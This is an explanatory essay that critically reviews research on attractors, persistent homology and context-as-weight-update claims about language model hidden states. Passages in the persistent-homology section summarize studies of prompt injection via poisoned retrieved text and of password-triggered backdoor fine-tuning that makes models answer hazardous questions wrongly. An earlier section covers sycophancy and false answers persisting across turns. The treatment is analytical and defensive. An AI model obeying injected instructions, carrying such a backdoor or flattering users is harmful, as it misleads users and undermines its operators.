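Talk of gravity wells fits the attractor reading best.

### What an attractor is

Suppose a system has a state s, and a rule F turns each state into the next:

```
s(k+1) = F( s(k) )
```

An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from all nearby starting points and doesn't leave once it is there. The starting points that lead to it are its basin. For example, suppose the state is one number and F halves it and adds 2. Starting from 10, the system goes to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, and keeps approaching the attractor, 4. If something pushes it from 4 to 6, it moves back toward 4, through 5 and 4.5.

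Now suppose F leaves every number unchanged. If half the starting points are near 0 and half are near 4, they stay in two clusters, but a point pushed from 4 to 3 stays at 3, so the clusters aren't attractors. *There are walls in language models* makes this distinction for hidden states that cluster by type of response, calling the clusters "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors".

### What counts as the state

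The full state s is the whole token sequence so far, or equivalently the stored keys and values together with the newest token, and each step adds a token to it. The hidden state at the newest token doesn't determine what comes next, because attention also uses the keys and values from every earlier position. Two conversations with the same newest hidden state could therefore continue differently.

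A growing sequence can never return to an earlier state, so any claim about returning must be about some summary of the sequence, such as the average hidden state over the last 50 tokens or the share of words in French. Because the software usually picks tokens at random, the summary returns to its typical range rather than to an exact value.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how easily choosing the wrong state can produce an apparent attractor. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) intervened at every token to push the hidden state at layer 24 or 28 towards another persona. With their stronger method, the state moved back by 98% to 100% of each push before the next one, in nearly the opposite direction.

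This return follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence of a powerful pull towards the original persona. The next token's state at layer 28 depends on the layers below, at that position and earlier ones. A push at layer 28 changes only the layers above, so it can affect the next token's state at layer 28 only by changing which word the model picks. The same return would happen in a network with random weights.

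The keys and values do carry information forward, so Sun and colleagues also overwrote those. The system prompt described a terse emergency nurse, and the replacements came from a run with an anxious coding student. Replacing layers 9 to 20 brought in the student's typical phrases and kept the wording varied. Replacing every layer gave similar alignment with the student's stored values (0.94, against 0.89 for layers 9 to 20), but the text fell into loops such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing only layers 1 to 8 gave 0.91 within those layers but almost none of the student's phrases. Closeness to a persona's typical activations therefore didn't determine how the model wrote. The experiment used only one pair of personas and one question, about a dead sourdough starter. The replacements also carried traces of the text the student persona had written.

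### Do layers pull related prompts together?

Some researchers treat each layer as a step and follow a prompt's hidden state from layer 0 to the last layer. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh argue that layers act as contractions (maps that bring points closer together) and that each concept has its own attractor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for 28 prompts about four fictional worlds, such as Narnia and Star Wars, formed four groups at layer 24.

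Their evidence for grouping is much stronger than their evidence for attraction. They estimate an attractor by averaging the hidden states for a concept at the layer where the concepts are best separated, but any set of points has an average, whether or not anything pulls the points towards it. They also fit a simple map that, applied repeatedly, carries the states from layer 0 to the chosen layer. The fitting procedure only allows contractions, so it would produce a contraction whatever the model did. It also fits a separate map for each concept, while the model applies the same layers to every prompt. A landscape with several basins would need a single map that sends Narnia prompts to one basin and Star Wars prompts to another.

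Adding an average to the hidden states changed the model's output. When the average was for a programming language, the model translated code into that language without being told to. This shows that adding the average can steer the model, but it doesn't show that hidden states return to the average after being moved away from it.

One of Chytas and Singh's results counts against the idea that each prompt creates its own attractor. They gave the model ten different instructions for generating new data from the same examples. At layer 16, the states grouped by example, regardless of the instruction. All ten instructions were for one kind of task, so more varied instructions might have separated the states.

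In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) used better controls to test one long prompt, a 1,631-token document defining an AI agent's identity. Seven paraphrases kept its meaning, and seven control documents had the same format but described other agents, such as a legal advisor. With activations averaged over all tokens at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the original and its paraphrases were 0.0070 apart in cosine distance and 0.0221 from the controls. The separation remained with three further controls that copied the original's section headings and command names.

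At the document's last token, however, the two distances did not differ significantly (at layer 8, for example, they were 0.234 and 0.238). This weakens any link to behaviour, since the last token can draw on the whole document but showed no sign of a shared region. The averaged result is also unsurprising, because paraphrases share subject matter. Paraphrases of a bread recipe would probably be closer to one another than to recipes for soup. Despite the title, Vasilenko claims only that the paraphrases occupy a tighter region, not that anything pulls states towards it.

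### Do conversations stay where they have been?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied persistence from one turn of a conversation to the next. They looked at three behaviours in three open models: refusing, giving false answers, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. For each behaviour, they estimated how likely it was to continue if present and to stay absent if absent:

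```
trace = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)
```

If the previous turn made no difference, the trace would be 1. It averaged 1.31 over six datasets and was highest for the two refusal datasets, at 1.57 and 1.59. In one of them, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer.

These numbers show a tendency that fades over later turns, although Simhi and colleagues describe the model as geometrically trapped. If each turn depended only on the one before, the 57-point gap between 90% and 33% would shrink to 32 points after two turns and 19 after three, and every conversation would approach the same refusal rate of about 77%. Earlier turns had some additional influence, so the tendency probably fades more slowly than this.

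The geometric evidence is an angle between two average hidden states, one for answers that showed the behaviour and one for answers that didn't. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). Much of this correlation comes from differences between the behaviours, with angles of 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, which may explain why they are easy to separate at the first answer token, where the researchers measured the angle.

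A more serious problem is that they put similar questions next to each other. Two harmful requests in a row could both lead to refusals even if the model ignored the first one. When they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same but the trace rose only slightly with the angle. They conclude that changing the topic removes the effect of the conversation history, but a model with no memory of the conversation would show the same pattern.

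They ran one test that helps separate the two explanations. On Llama-3.1-8B, they held the question fixed and compared the model's answers after different previous behaviour. Adding up their published probabilities gives an average trace of only 1.10, with 1.17 and 1.05 for the refusal datasets. History still seems to matter, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

None of these tests included a disturbance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted foreign text as a disturbance. The final outputs fell into clusters. Even two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so a disturbed run that ends in a different cluster isn't necessarily evidence that the disturbance had an effect.

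Recovery depended on how much of the conversation the software kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved 36% of runs out of their starting cluster. When it kept the full history, 400 tokens moved about 50% of runs and 1,500 tokens moved 75% to 80%. Some of the apparent recovery with the shorter history therefore happened because the software had deleted the inserted text, so a test for attractors has to keep that text in the context.

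### Regions that come from the measurement

The forum thread *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama* shows how a map of attractors can go wrong. Its author measured several quantities for each generated token, including the length of the hidden state, its change since the previous token and the uncertainty of the next prediction. The author then clustered the results and found a few regions that the model kept revisiting.

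A commenter built a similar map from 24 runs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The commenter used K-means, a clustering method that always returns the number of regions requested, in this case five. The map worked on new prompts, so it captured something repeatable. But when the commenter clustered only the single-number measurements, the regions agreed with the full map at about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clustering only the hidden vectors gave about 0.05. The regions therefore mostly reflected how confident the model was and how fast its state was changing.

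The commenter's first version also produced two very clean clusters, one containing only first tokens and the other only second tokens. The first token has no previous token to measure a change from, so the code had filled in zero. Both clusters disappeared once the commenter excluded those tokens.

Runs barely stayed in the remaining regions. The median visit lasted one token, and the chance of staying for another token was 27%, compared with 24% when the commenter shuffled the order of the tokens. The commenter proposed pushing states out of a region to see whether they came back, but did not run this test.

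A related thread, *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, reports recurring "regimes" that classifiers could still detect after a rotation of the hidden states. A commenter pointed out that this is expected if the researcher retrains the classifier after the rotation, because rotation preserves all distances and angles. In the commenter's small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the step number alone strongly predicted the labels for early, middle and late phases.

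### Self-descriptions and maps

When a chatbot responds to the "curving" prompt by describing its gravity wells, the description is generated text, not a measurement of its hidden states. The prompt defines the terms and requests "appropriate visuals", so a model that follows instructions will use those terms regardless of its hidden states. The description could still be true, but checking it requires recorded activations. For instance, a researcher could change the hidden states while keeping the prompt the same and see whether the description changes to match.

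Some of the maps in *LLM "curving" via prompting* seem to come from a model's hidden states. A commenter worked out what they plot in plainer terms. "Attractor hold" appears to be the rescaled average length of the vectors in deep layers, and "topological curvature" is based on the uncertainty of the next-token prediction. Both quantities are legitimate, but neither measures attraction or topology.

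Two-dimensional plots add further problems, because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the points vary most, so it can hide a gap that lies in a third. It can also change the apparent shape. A ring seen edge-on looks like a line, and a coiled spring seen from one end looks like a ring, although the wire has no closed loop. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbours together but distort larger distances. Cluster sizes and gap widths in these plots can be misleading, and a continuous cloud of points can appear as separate clusters.

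Even an accurate density map would show only where states are. A dark patch labelled "gravity well" may contain many points because many inputs start there, as with the two clusters under the rule that changes nothing. To find out where a state would go after a push, researchers have to change the activations and measure what happens.

### A test of the attractor reading

A fair test needs an open-weight model and control prompts that share everything with the claimed prompt except the feature that supposedly matters. A commenter in *LLM "curving" via prompting* suggested most of these controls:

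| Control prompt | What it rules out if the claimed prompt does better |
|---|---|
| Plain text of the same length | Any long prompt has the effect |
| Abstract text of the same length, without physics | Abstract language is enough |
| A passage about gravity and fields, with no instruction to self-organize | Physics vocabulary is enough |
| The claimed prompt with "self-assembly" and "self-organization" exchanged | The definitions don't matter |

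Every prompt should have the same number of tokens and end with the same task, such as explaining why bread rises. The original task, a poem about self-organization, would bring in that topic's vocabulary under any prompt. The researcher runs each prompt on many tasks with, say, ten random seeds, and uses half of the tasks to choose a layer and a way to summarize its activations, such as averaging the hidden states over the last 50 tokens. The other half is for testing.

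After 200 tokens of each answer, the researcher makes a copy of the run and inserts the same unrelated passage into it. Both versions then continue with their full history. The quantity to follow is:

```
excess(k) = distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, k tokens after the passage
            − distance between two undisturbed runs with different seeds
```

The subtraction accounts for runs drifting apart by chance. Measurement should start once the 50-token window has moved past the inserted passage. If the prompt creates an attractor, the excess should fall to about zero, and faster or after larger disturbances than under any control. Inserting longer passages would show how large a disturbance can be before runs stop returning to the supposed basin.

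An ordinary instruction might pass this test too. If a researcher inserts an English sentence into an answer governed by "Answer in French", the model will probably go back to French, because the instruction is still in the context. Calling French an attractor would then add little to saying that the model follows the instruction. To test whether the pattern sustains itself, the researcher would also have to delete the prompt after 200 tokens, recompute the hidden states for the answer so far without it, and then repeat the disturbance. If the answer still recovers, its own text is enough to maintain the pattern.

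The last step is patching, in which the researcher copies the keys and values at the claimed prompt's tokens into a run with a control prompt and checks whether recovery speeds up. The two prompts have to be the same length for this. Copying the control prompt's keys and values into the claimed prompt's run should remove the faster recovery. If keys and values from the physics passage speed up recovery just as much, the vocabulary explains the effect and the instruction to self-organize adds nothing.

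## Measuring shape with persistent homology

The number of pieces and holes in a point cloud depends on how close two points must be to count as connected. Persistent homology varies this distance across its full range and records the values at which each piece or hole appears and disappears.

### Growing the distance threshold

Start with a threshold ε of zero, so that every point is its own piece. Then raise ε gradually and apply two rules:

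```
join points i and j          when || h_i − h_j || ≤ ε
fill in the triangle i, j, k when all three of its sides are present
```

As ε grows, pieces merge. New sides can also close a loop around an empty space, and the loop lasts until filled triangles cover it. Each piece or loop gets a bar, which runs from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it vanishes. The full set of bars is the cloud's barcode. H0 refers to pieces and H1 to loops. The method also covers higher-dimensional hollow spaces, but these take much more computation.

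The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate pieces when ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the four sides appear, joining the corners into one piece and enclosing a loop. The diagonals, which are about 1.414 long, appear at that threshold and the triangles fill in, so the loop vanishes.

Researchers usually treat long bars as structure and short ones as noise, because small errors can't change a long bar much. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *TIPS* that if no distance between two points changes by more than δ, no merge moves by more than δ, and the length of the longest loop bar changes by at most 2δ.

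### Stretching the square

Now stretch the square to three times its width:

| Points | Merges at | Loop appears | Loop fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 1 by 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.414 |
| Rectangle, 3 by 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 3.162 |

Stretching the square into a rectangle shortened the loop's bar from 0.414 to 0.162, even though the figure got bigger. The stretch tears nothing and can be reversed by squeezing, so the outline through the corners is a single closed loop in both cases. But at ε = 1.2, the square is one piece with a loop, while the rectangle is two pieces with no loop. A researcher who compared them at that threshold would wrongly conclude that the shape had split in two.

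An invertible affine map (y = Mx + b, where M doesn't flatten any direction) can't create or destroy a piece or a hole, but it can change almost every bar in the barcode. A changed barcode therefore shows that distances have changed, but showing that the topology has changed takes further evidence.

Sliding or rotating a cloud leaves its barcode unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies every number in it by the same factor. Jiang, Tang and colleagues remove the effect of scale by dividing the length of each loop's bar by the largest distance between any two points in the cloud. This doesn't remove the effect of stretching the cloud in one direction. The loop's bar is 29% of the largest distance for the square and 5% for the rectangle.

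Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that changing the question transforms the cloud of last-token states roughly as an affine map would. If the map were exactly affine and invertible, asking about emotion instead of topic would leave the cloud's topology unchanged, however much it regrouped the stories.

However, the affine fit isn't exact, and the small part it misses could include a tear or a new hole. The fitted matrix also isn't invertible over the whole space. Their Llama 3 states have 4,096 coordinates, but each fit on the emotional stories used about 1,536 examples. With so few examples, ridge regression, the fitting method they used, gives a matrix of rank at most 1,535, which sends the remaining directions to zero. The matrix may still map different stories to different points, but if it nearly flattens a direction that matters to the shape, it could close a hole, as pressing a ring into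 a line does.

### A finite cloud has no holes of its own

Strictly speaking, a set of a thousand distinct points has a thousand separate pieces and no holes. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states, so changing the instruction before a thousand stories replaces one set of a thousand points with another that has the same topology.

A claim about holes must therefore be about an underlying shape from which the points are sampled, much as the positions of cars might reveal a ring road. The existence of this shape is an assumption. Text is made of discrete tokens, so there is no continuous path from one story to another, and even all possible prompts would give separate points.

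Sampling can also produce loops in a barcode when the underlying shape has no holes. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, a study of fine-tuning. They drew random points from a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions, with as many points and coordinates as their data. The bell curve has no holes, but the barcode of the sampled points contained about 238 loops. Hundreds of loops in the barcode of a cloud of hidden states are therefore not evidence of hundreds of holes.

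### Injected instructions and a "compressed" shape

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology to study prompt injection in six chat models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the main analysis, each point is the hidden state of one prompt's last token at one layer. Every prompt combines a user's request with a retrieved text. In the "poisoned" prompts, that text also contains an instruction to do a second task.

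At each of five layers, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned prompts. They reduced each sample's barcode to 41 numbers, such as the average merging distance and the number of loops.

The poisoned clouds merged at larger distances. They also had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. These are the average differences for Mistral 7B:

| Layer | Extra loops in the clean clouds | How much later loops appeared in the poisoned clouds |
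|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 0 |
| 8 | 119 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 155 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 154 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 166 | 14.74 |

Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". The name is confusing because "compression" refers to the drop in the number of loops, while the poisoned clouds are more spread out. The pattern was fairly consistent across the six models. The main exceptions were the last layer of Phi-3-mini, where the poisoned clouds had 136 more loops, and Llama 3 70B, where the difference in loop count had no consistent direction.

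Scaling up the clean cloud would also produce larger merging distances and later, longer loops. Scaling can't change the number of loops, so the drop in that number is better evidence that the poisoned cloud has a different shape. But stretching can change the number. For example, flattening a round random cloud towards a line removes most of its accidental loops. The results therefore show a fairly consistent change in geometry, but they don't show that an injected instruction adds or removes a hole.

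The two groups of prompts also contain different text. The injected tasks came from several collections, including requests for harmful content, and this variety could spread the cloud out even if a model ignored every injected instruction. A better comparison would add equally long and varied text with no instructions.

A separate measurement suggests that the geometry doesn't simply track whether the model obeys. For each prompt, Fay and colleagues measured how evenly its 30 nearest neighbours spread across different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean prompts when the model carried out or overlooked an attack, and less even when it refused one. They chose 30 neighbours because that gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned prompts, so the gap is probably exaggerated.

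### A password and a change of weights

Fay and colleagues report the same signature for a second attack, backdoor fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics unless the prompt contained a password.

However, both of the clouds they compared came from the fine-tuned model, one with the password and one without. Fine-tuning gave the password its effect, but because both clouds came from the same weights, the difference between them comes from the prompt. To isolate the effect of the weights, a researcher would run the same prompts before and after training, as Malhotra and colleagues did with 750 fixed prompts.

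The password experiment is the closest these studies come to testing the shape reading, because the questions stayed the same and only the password differed. Its results were less consistent than those for injected instructions. In Llama, loops appeared later without the password at all five layers. In Mistral, they appeared later without the password at layers 1 and 8, but later with it from layer 16 onward, by 14.6 at the last layer. There were usually more loops with the password, though the difference nearly vanished at Mistral's layer 24.

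Adding the password also makes the prompt longer. Testing a wrong password of the same length would show whether the change in shape comes from unlocking the model or just from the extra text.

### What a point stands for

A loop in a point cloud describes how different prompts relate to one another if each point is a prompt, or how the words of a single prompt relate if each point is a word.

Fay and colleagues' second analysis shows how much this choice matters. For each prompt, they plotted every coordinate of the hidden state as a point, with its value in one layer on one axis and its value in the next layer on the other. In Mistral, loops were more prominent for clean prompts in earlier layers, but became more prominent for poisoned ones around layer 12. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates, so it depends on matching each coordinate with itself in the next layer.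 The result also depends on the coordinate system, because rotating all the hidden states would give very different plots without changing any distance between prompts.

Persistent homology normally treats each layer separately. Zigzag persistence instead follows each piece or loop from one layer to the next. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to four models with 32 layers each. Each point was again a prompt's last-token state. At every layer, they linked each point to its four nearest neighbours, however far away, and filled in the triangles. Between consecutive layers, they added a step that kept only the links present in both. The resulting bars measure how many layers a loop survives, rather than the range of distances over which it exists.

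They describe four phases. Early layers produced many loops that soon vanished, which suggests that the prompts' positions were changing quickly. Loops that formed in the middle layers tended to last. Later layers made smaller adjustments, and the last two or three rearranged the prompts again as the model prepared its output.

Linking nearest neighbours removes the problem of scale, since enlarging a cloud doesn't change which points are nearest, although stretching it unevenly can. The study didn't vary an instruction. Its prompts were short texts for sentiment analysis, passages from a general collection, mathematical problems and computer code, so the phases describe how layers rearrange different texts. To study an instruction, a researcher could put two instructions before the same texts and compare how long the loops last.

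To detect questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary information, Jiang, Tang and colleagues made a separate cloud for each question, with one point per token. They reduced each question's barcode at one layer to seven numbers and trained a classifier on those numbers. On AmbigQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, the classifier's macro-F1 score averaged 78.6% across eight models. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight.

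This result shows that clear and ambiguous questions have different token clouds, but not that an instruction changes the cloud of a question whose wording stays the same.

The points can also represent parts of the model. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), each point is one head's attention pattern while the model processes a response.

| Study | One point is | The cloud describes |
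|---|---|---|
| Fay and colleagues, main analysis | One prompt at one layer | How prompts relate to one another |
| Fay and colleagues, second analysis | One coordinate in two layers | How values change between layers |
| Gardinazzi and colleagues | One prompt, followed through the layers | How layers rearrange prompts |
| Jiang, Tang and colleagues | One token of a question | How the parts of one prompt relate |
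| Malhotra and colleagues | One prompt at one stage of training | How training rearranges prompts |
| *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* | One attention head | How heads differ in where they attend |

### What else can change a barcode

A longer prompt has more points in its token cloud, and more points tend to lie closer together. The clear questions in AmbigQA are often rewrites that add missing details, so they are probably longer than the ambiguous ones. Jiang, Tang and colleagues did not include a baseline classifier given only the number of tokens.

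Their results on CLAMBER, a dataset with nine categories, make this a serious concern. In all eight models, the classifier found every question in the category where examples in the prompt create a contradiction, but it recognized only 27% to 33% of the well-posed questions. Adding examples makes a prompt longer and changes its format, so the perfect score may have little to do with contradiction.

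The best way to control for length is to match it from the start. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) reports token counts for each version of its test sentences, and the averages differ by at most 0.8 tokens, too little to explain the changes in geometry. When lengths can't be matched, a second analysis can help. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models at the sentence level, then checked the result against clouds of response tokens, where the error in the estimated distance depends on length. The two sets of distances between models had a rank correlation of 0.98, so unequal lengths probably made little difference.

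**Sample size.** Fay and colleagues also tested attacks that people had written to get past defences. The clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4. Compression could explain this difference, but the attack cloud also had fewer distinct points, which alone could reduce the number of loops. Every distinct point starts as a piece, and the barcodes listed 64 pieces for the clean cloud and 50 for the attack cloud.

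Some summaries of a barcode depend almost entirely on sample size. Persistence entropy measures how evenly length is shared among the bars:

```
entropy = − sum of p_i · ln(p_i),  where p_i = length of bar i / total length of all bars
```

The entropy's largest possible value is the logarithm of the number of bars. Malhotra and colleagues used samples of 160 points, which give 159 bars, one per merge, so the maximum is ln(159), or about 5.07. Their random cloud scored about 5.07, and the models' scores after fine-tuning were close to this. Scores this close to the maximum mostly reflect the number of points sampled.

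Researchers should use equal numbers of distinct points, repeat the analysis at several sample sizes and compare the result with a random point cloud. Fay and colleagues varied the sample size for Mistral's layer 16 and found that the separation between clean and poisoned barcodes grew with sample size, then levelled off between 1,000 and 1,500 points.

A single outlier can erase a hole. If we add a point at the centre of the square, it connects to all four corners at ε = 0.707. When the sides appear at 1, each one completes a triangle with the centre, so no loop forms. Outliers can also distort averages. In the test with human-written attacks, the median merging distance rose from 56.1 to 58.9, in line with a more spread-out cloud, but the mean fell from 55.4 to 51.7 because a few attack prompts were extremely close together. Researchers can limit these effects by reporting medians and checking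 whether a loop remains after they remove a few points at random.

The barcode depends on how distance is measured. The states (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in ordinary distance, but their cosine distance is zero because they point the same way. A prompt that only makes states longer would therefore change the barcode based on ordinary distance but not the one based on cosine distance. Neither measure is correct for every purpose, so a claim about a hole is more convincing if the hole appears with both.

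Jiang, Tang and colleagues used PCA to reduce the number of coordinates before computing barcodes. This can remove a hole that exists in the full space, just as a ring seen edge-on looks like a line. The simplest control is to compute distances from the full hidden states. If that isn't practical, the researcher can apply the same projection to both prompts and vary the number of dimensions it keeps.

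### Does topology add anything to simpler distances?

The barcode comes entirely from distances between points, so it can't contain information that the full table of distances lacks. It could still summarize that table better than an average or a measure of spread does.

The bars for pieces are a fairly ordinary distance summary. As Jiang, Tang and colleagues point out, the merging distances are exactly the lengths of the links in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. Only the loops go beyond this, so removing them is a good test of whether they help:

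| Numbers given to the classifier | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces only | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| Loops only | 66.7% | 25.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Loops added nothing on AmbigQA and about 3 points on CLAMBER. The CLAMBER gain appeared in all eight models, so loops probably carry some additional information, although it could come from length and format. A classifier using seven selected coordinates of the hidden state averaged 75.5% on AmbigQA and beat the barcode in three of the eight models. A probe using all the coordinates would have been a stronger comparison.

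Jiang, Tang and colleagues also used barcodes to choose examples for steering. For each question, they found training questions with similar barcodes and built a steering vector from the models' activations on them. With this steering, the models acknowledged the problem with a question 51% of the time on average, compared with 27% for a baseline that steered along seven selected coordinates. The two methods differ in more than their use of topology, so topology may not have caused the improvement. A fairer baseline would use the same steering method but choose examples at random or by ordinary distance between average states.

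In Fay and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on the barcodes correctly classified every test sample as clean or poisoned. A simple linear method classified single prompts, which is harder, with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at the other four layers. Each barcode summarized thousands of prompts, so even a slight average difference between clean and poisoned prompts would be easy to detect.

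The samples also overlapped. Each of the 128 samples contained 4,096 prompts from a pool of about 62,000, so the average prompt appeared in about eight samples, and the training and test samples must have shared many prompts. Malhotra and colleagues warn that treating overlapping samples as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance. A classifier given only the average distance between points in each sample would be a useful baseline.

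Malhotra and colleagues compared topology with simpler measures by tracking each cloud's centre, total variance and average distance between points as they fine-tuned their models. These measures and the barcodes changed rapidly at first. In Gemma-3-1B, the centre and variance had almost stopped changing by about step 35, but the loops continued to change.

This is the best evidence here that barcodes detect something simple averages miss. The extra changes may not matter, though, since refusal rates in three of the four models stayed near 2% to 3%. The measure also adds up changes across all the loops, including accidental ones, so many tiny movements could keep it high. Comparing the full tables of distances from one checkpoint to the next would be a stricter test of topology.

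Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence to choose which layers to remove from a model with the least damage. They compared it with two simpler measures of how similar neighbouring layers are, which selected the same layers as each other. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, zigzag persistence did better in five, worse in three and equally well in three. The largest gain was for Mistral on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 53.2% with zigzag persistence and 38.2% with the simpler measures. On the same test, Llama 2 scored 37.4% with zigzag persistence and 44.0% with the simpler measures.

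None of these experiments shows whether a prompt creates a new hole in the cloud of activations or only stretches it. To test this, a researcher could run the same inputs under two prompts and use half of the inputs to fit an invertible affine map from the first prompt's cloud to the second's. The fit would need either many more inputs than coordinates or a projection to fewer dimensions. The researcher would then apply the map to the other half and compare the barcode of the mapped cloud with that of the real cloud from the second prompt. If the barcodes differ no more than they do between samples, stretching is enough to explain the change. A long-lived loop that appears only in the real cloud, recurs with new inputs and is absent under a control prompt of the same length would be much better evidence that the prompt had changed the topology.

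## Whether a prompt changes the weights

Ordinary prompting does not change a model's weights. The software reads them to generate text, and only training changes them. The forum post about "curving" attributes its gravity wells to the model's "weight distribution", but a prompt does not alter that distribution.

Anyone with an open-weight model can confirm that a prompt doesn't change the weights with a checksum, a short code calculated from every byte of some data. They calculate a checksum of the parameters in memory, run the prompt for any number of turns, and calculate the checksum again. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the checksum, so if the two match, the conversation did not change the weights.

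### What persists after an answer

A deployed chatbot can still carry something over from one message or chat to the next:

| What persists | How it affects a later answer |
|---|---|
| Conversation text | The software sends it to the model again with each new message |
| Cached keys and values | They save the model from processing the same opening text twice |
| Saved memories | The software inserts notes about the user into new prompts |

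Cached keys and values can't carry a prompt's effect into a chat that lacks the prompt, although they look the most like a change to the model because a server may hold them between requests. OpenAI explains that a request can reuse a cache entry only if its whole opening section matches the stored one, so the new request must already contain the old prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes or one hour, after which the company deletes the cached keys and values. Microsoft offers up to 24 hours and doesn't share caches between subscriptions.

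Saved memories can make it look as if a prompt changed the model's weights. Suppose someone tries the gravity-well prompt on Monday, and the product saves a note that this user likes physics metaphors. On Tuesday, the model brings up gravity wells in a new chat, though the user hasn't mentioned them, because the product has added the note to Tuesday's prompt, where the user may not see it.

Old instructions can also remain in effect within a session after someone edits them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* says that edits to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the company's coding agent, don't apply mid-session. This is presumably because the session's context still contains the old version.

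Some experimental agents update their weights as they work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that learn only through their context with agents that also train. Adding one training method, GRPO, raised the average score under every way of managing the context. On AppWorld, one of the benchmarks, GRPO reduced wrong submissions, while another method, SDPO, increased them. These weight updates need a separate training step, which an ordinary chat doesn't have.

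### Rewriting a context as a weight change

A prompt arguably changes the weights in a mathematical sense. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context's effect on a layer is equivalent to a small change in the weights of that layer's MLP.

Let W be the first weight matrix in the MLP. For one token, call the input to W a when the context is missing and a' when it is present. The context changes this input but not W. We want a matrix M that, when added to W, gives the same output without the context:

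```
(W + M)·a = W·a'
      M·a = W·(a' − a)

M = W·(a' − a)·aᵀ / |a|²
```

The last line solves the equation as long as a isn't zero, because multiplying M by a produces aᵀ·a, which equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. Every row of M is a multiple of aᵀ, so M has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues show that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. M also has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a.

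Suppose W doubles the second coordinate and keeps the first, and the context moves a token's input from (1, 0) to (1, 1):

```
W = [1 0]     a  = (1, 0)     W·a  = (1, 0)
    [0 2]     a' = (1, 1)     W·a' = (1, 2)

M = [0 0]     W + M = [1 0]     (W + M)·a = (1, 2)
    [2 0]             [2 2]
```

The edited matrix turns the input without the context into the output with it. Now take another token in the same prompt, whose input the context moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The formula gives a different edit:

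```
M = [0 1]     W + M = [1 1]     (W + M)·(0, 1) = (1, 2)
    [0 0]             [0 2]
```

The edit for (1, 0) has no effect when the input is (0, 1). The output is still (0, 2), as with the original W, because the two inputs are perpendicular.

A real transformer layer needs a further correction, because the residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP. Dherin and colleagues make this correction by adding a' − a to the bias vector at the end of the MLP. This works like steering, except that the added vector is specific to the token. Many current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows how to put the correction into other parameters instead. The result covers the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and several other model families.

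One test used a prompt asking Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. An edited copy of the model had to produce the same forecast without the prompt. With 32-bit numbers, the copy's output matched the original's at every token. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the edit raised this to 100%.

### What the equivalence proves

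Dherin and colleagues prove that, for a given token and context, changing the weights could have produced exactly the same output, not that the model changed them. They call the update "implicit" because the hardware never performs it. The formula also includes a', so a researcher has to run the unedited model with the context before calculating the edit that would replace the context.

The edits don't last from one token to the next. In the Mars test, Goldwaser and colleagues calculated new weights for each token, and each set had to account for the prompt and everything generated so far. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, show that every position in every layer has its own update. A 200-token answer from a 32-layer model would therefore take 6,400 sets of edits. In small transformers trained on a regression task, they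 found no particular pattern in how the last token's updates aligned across layers.

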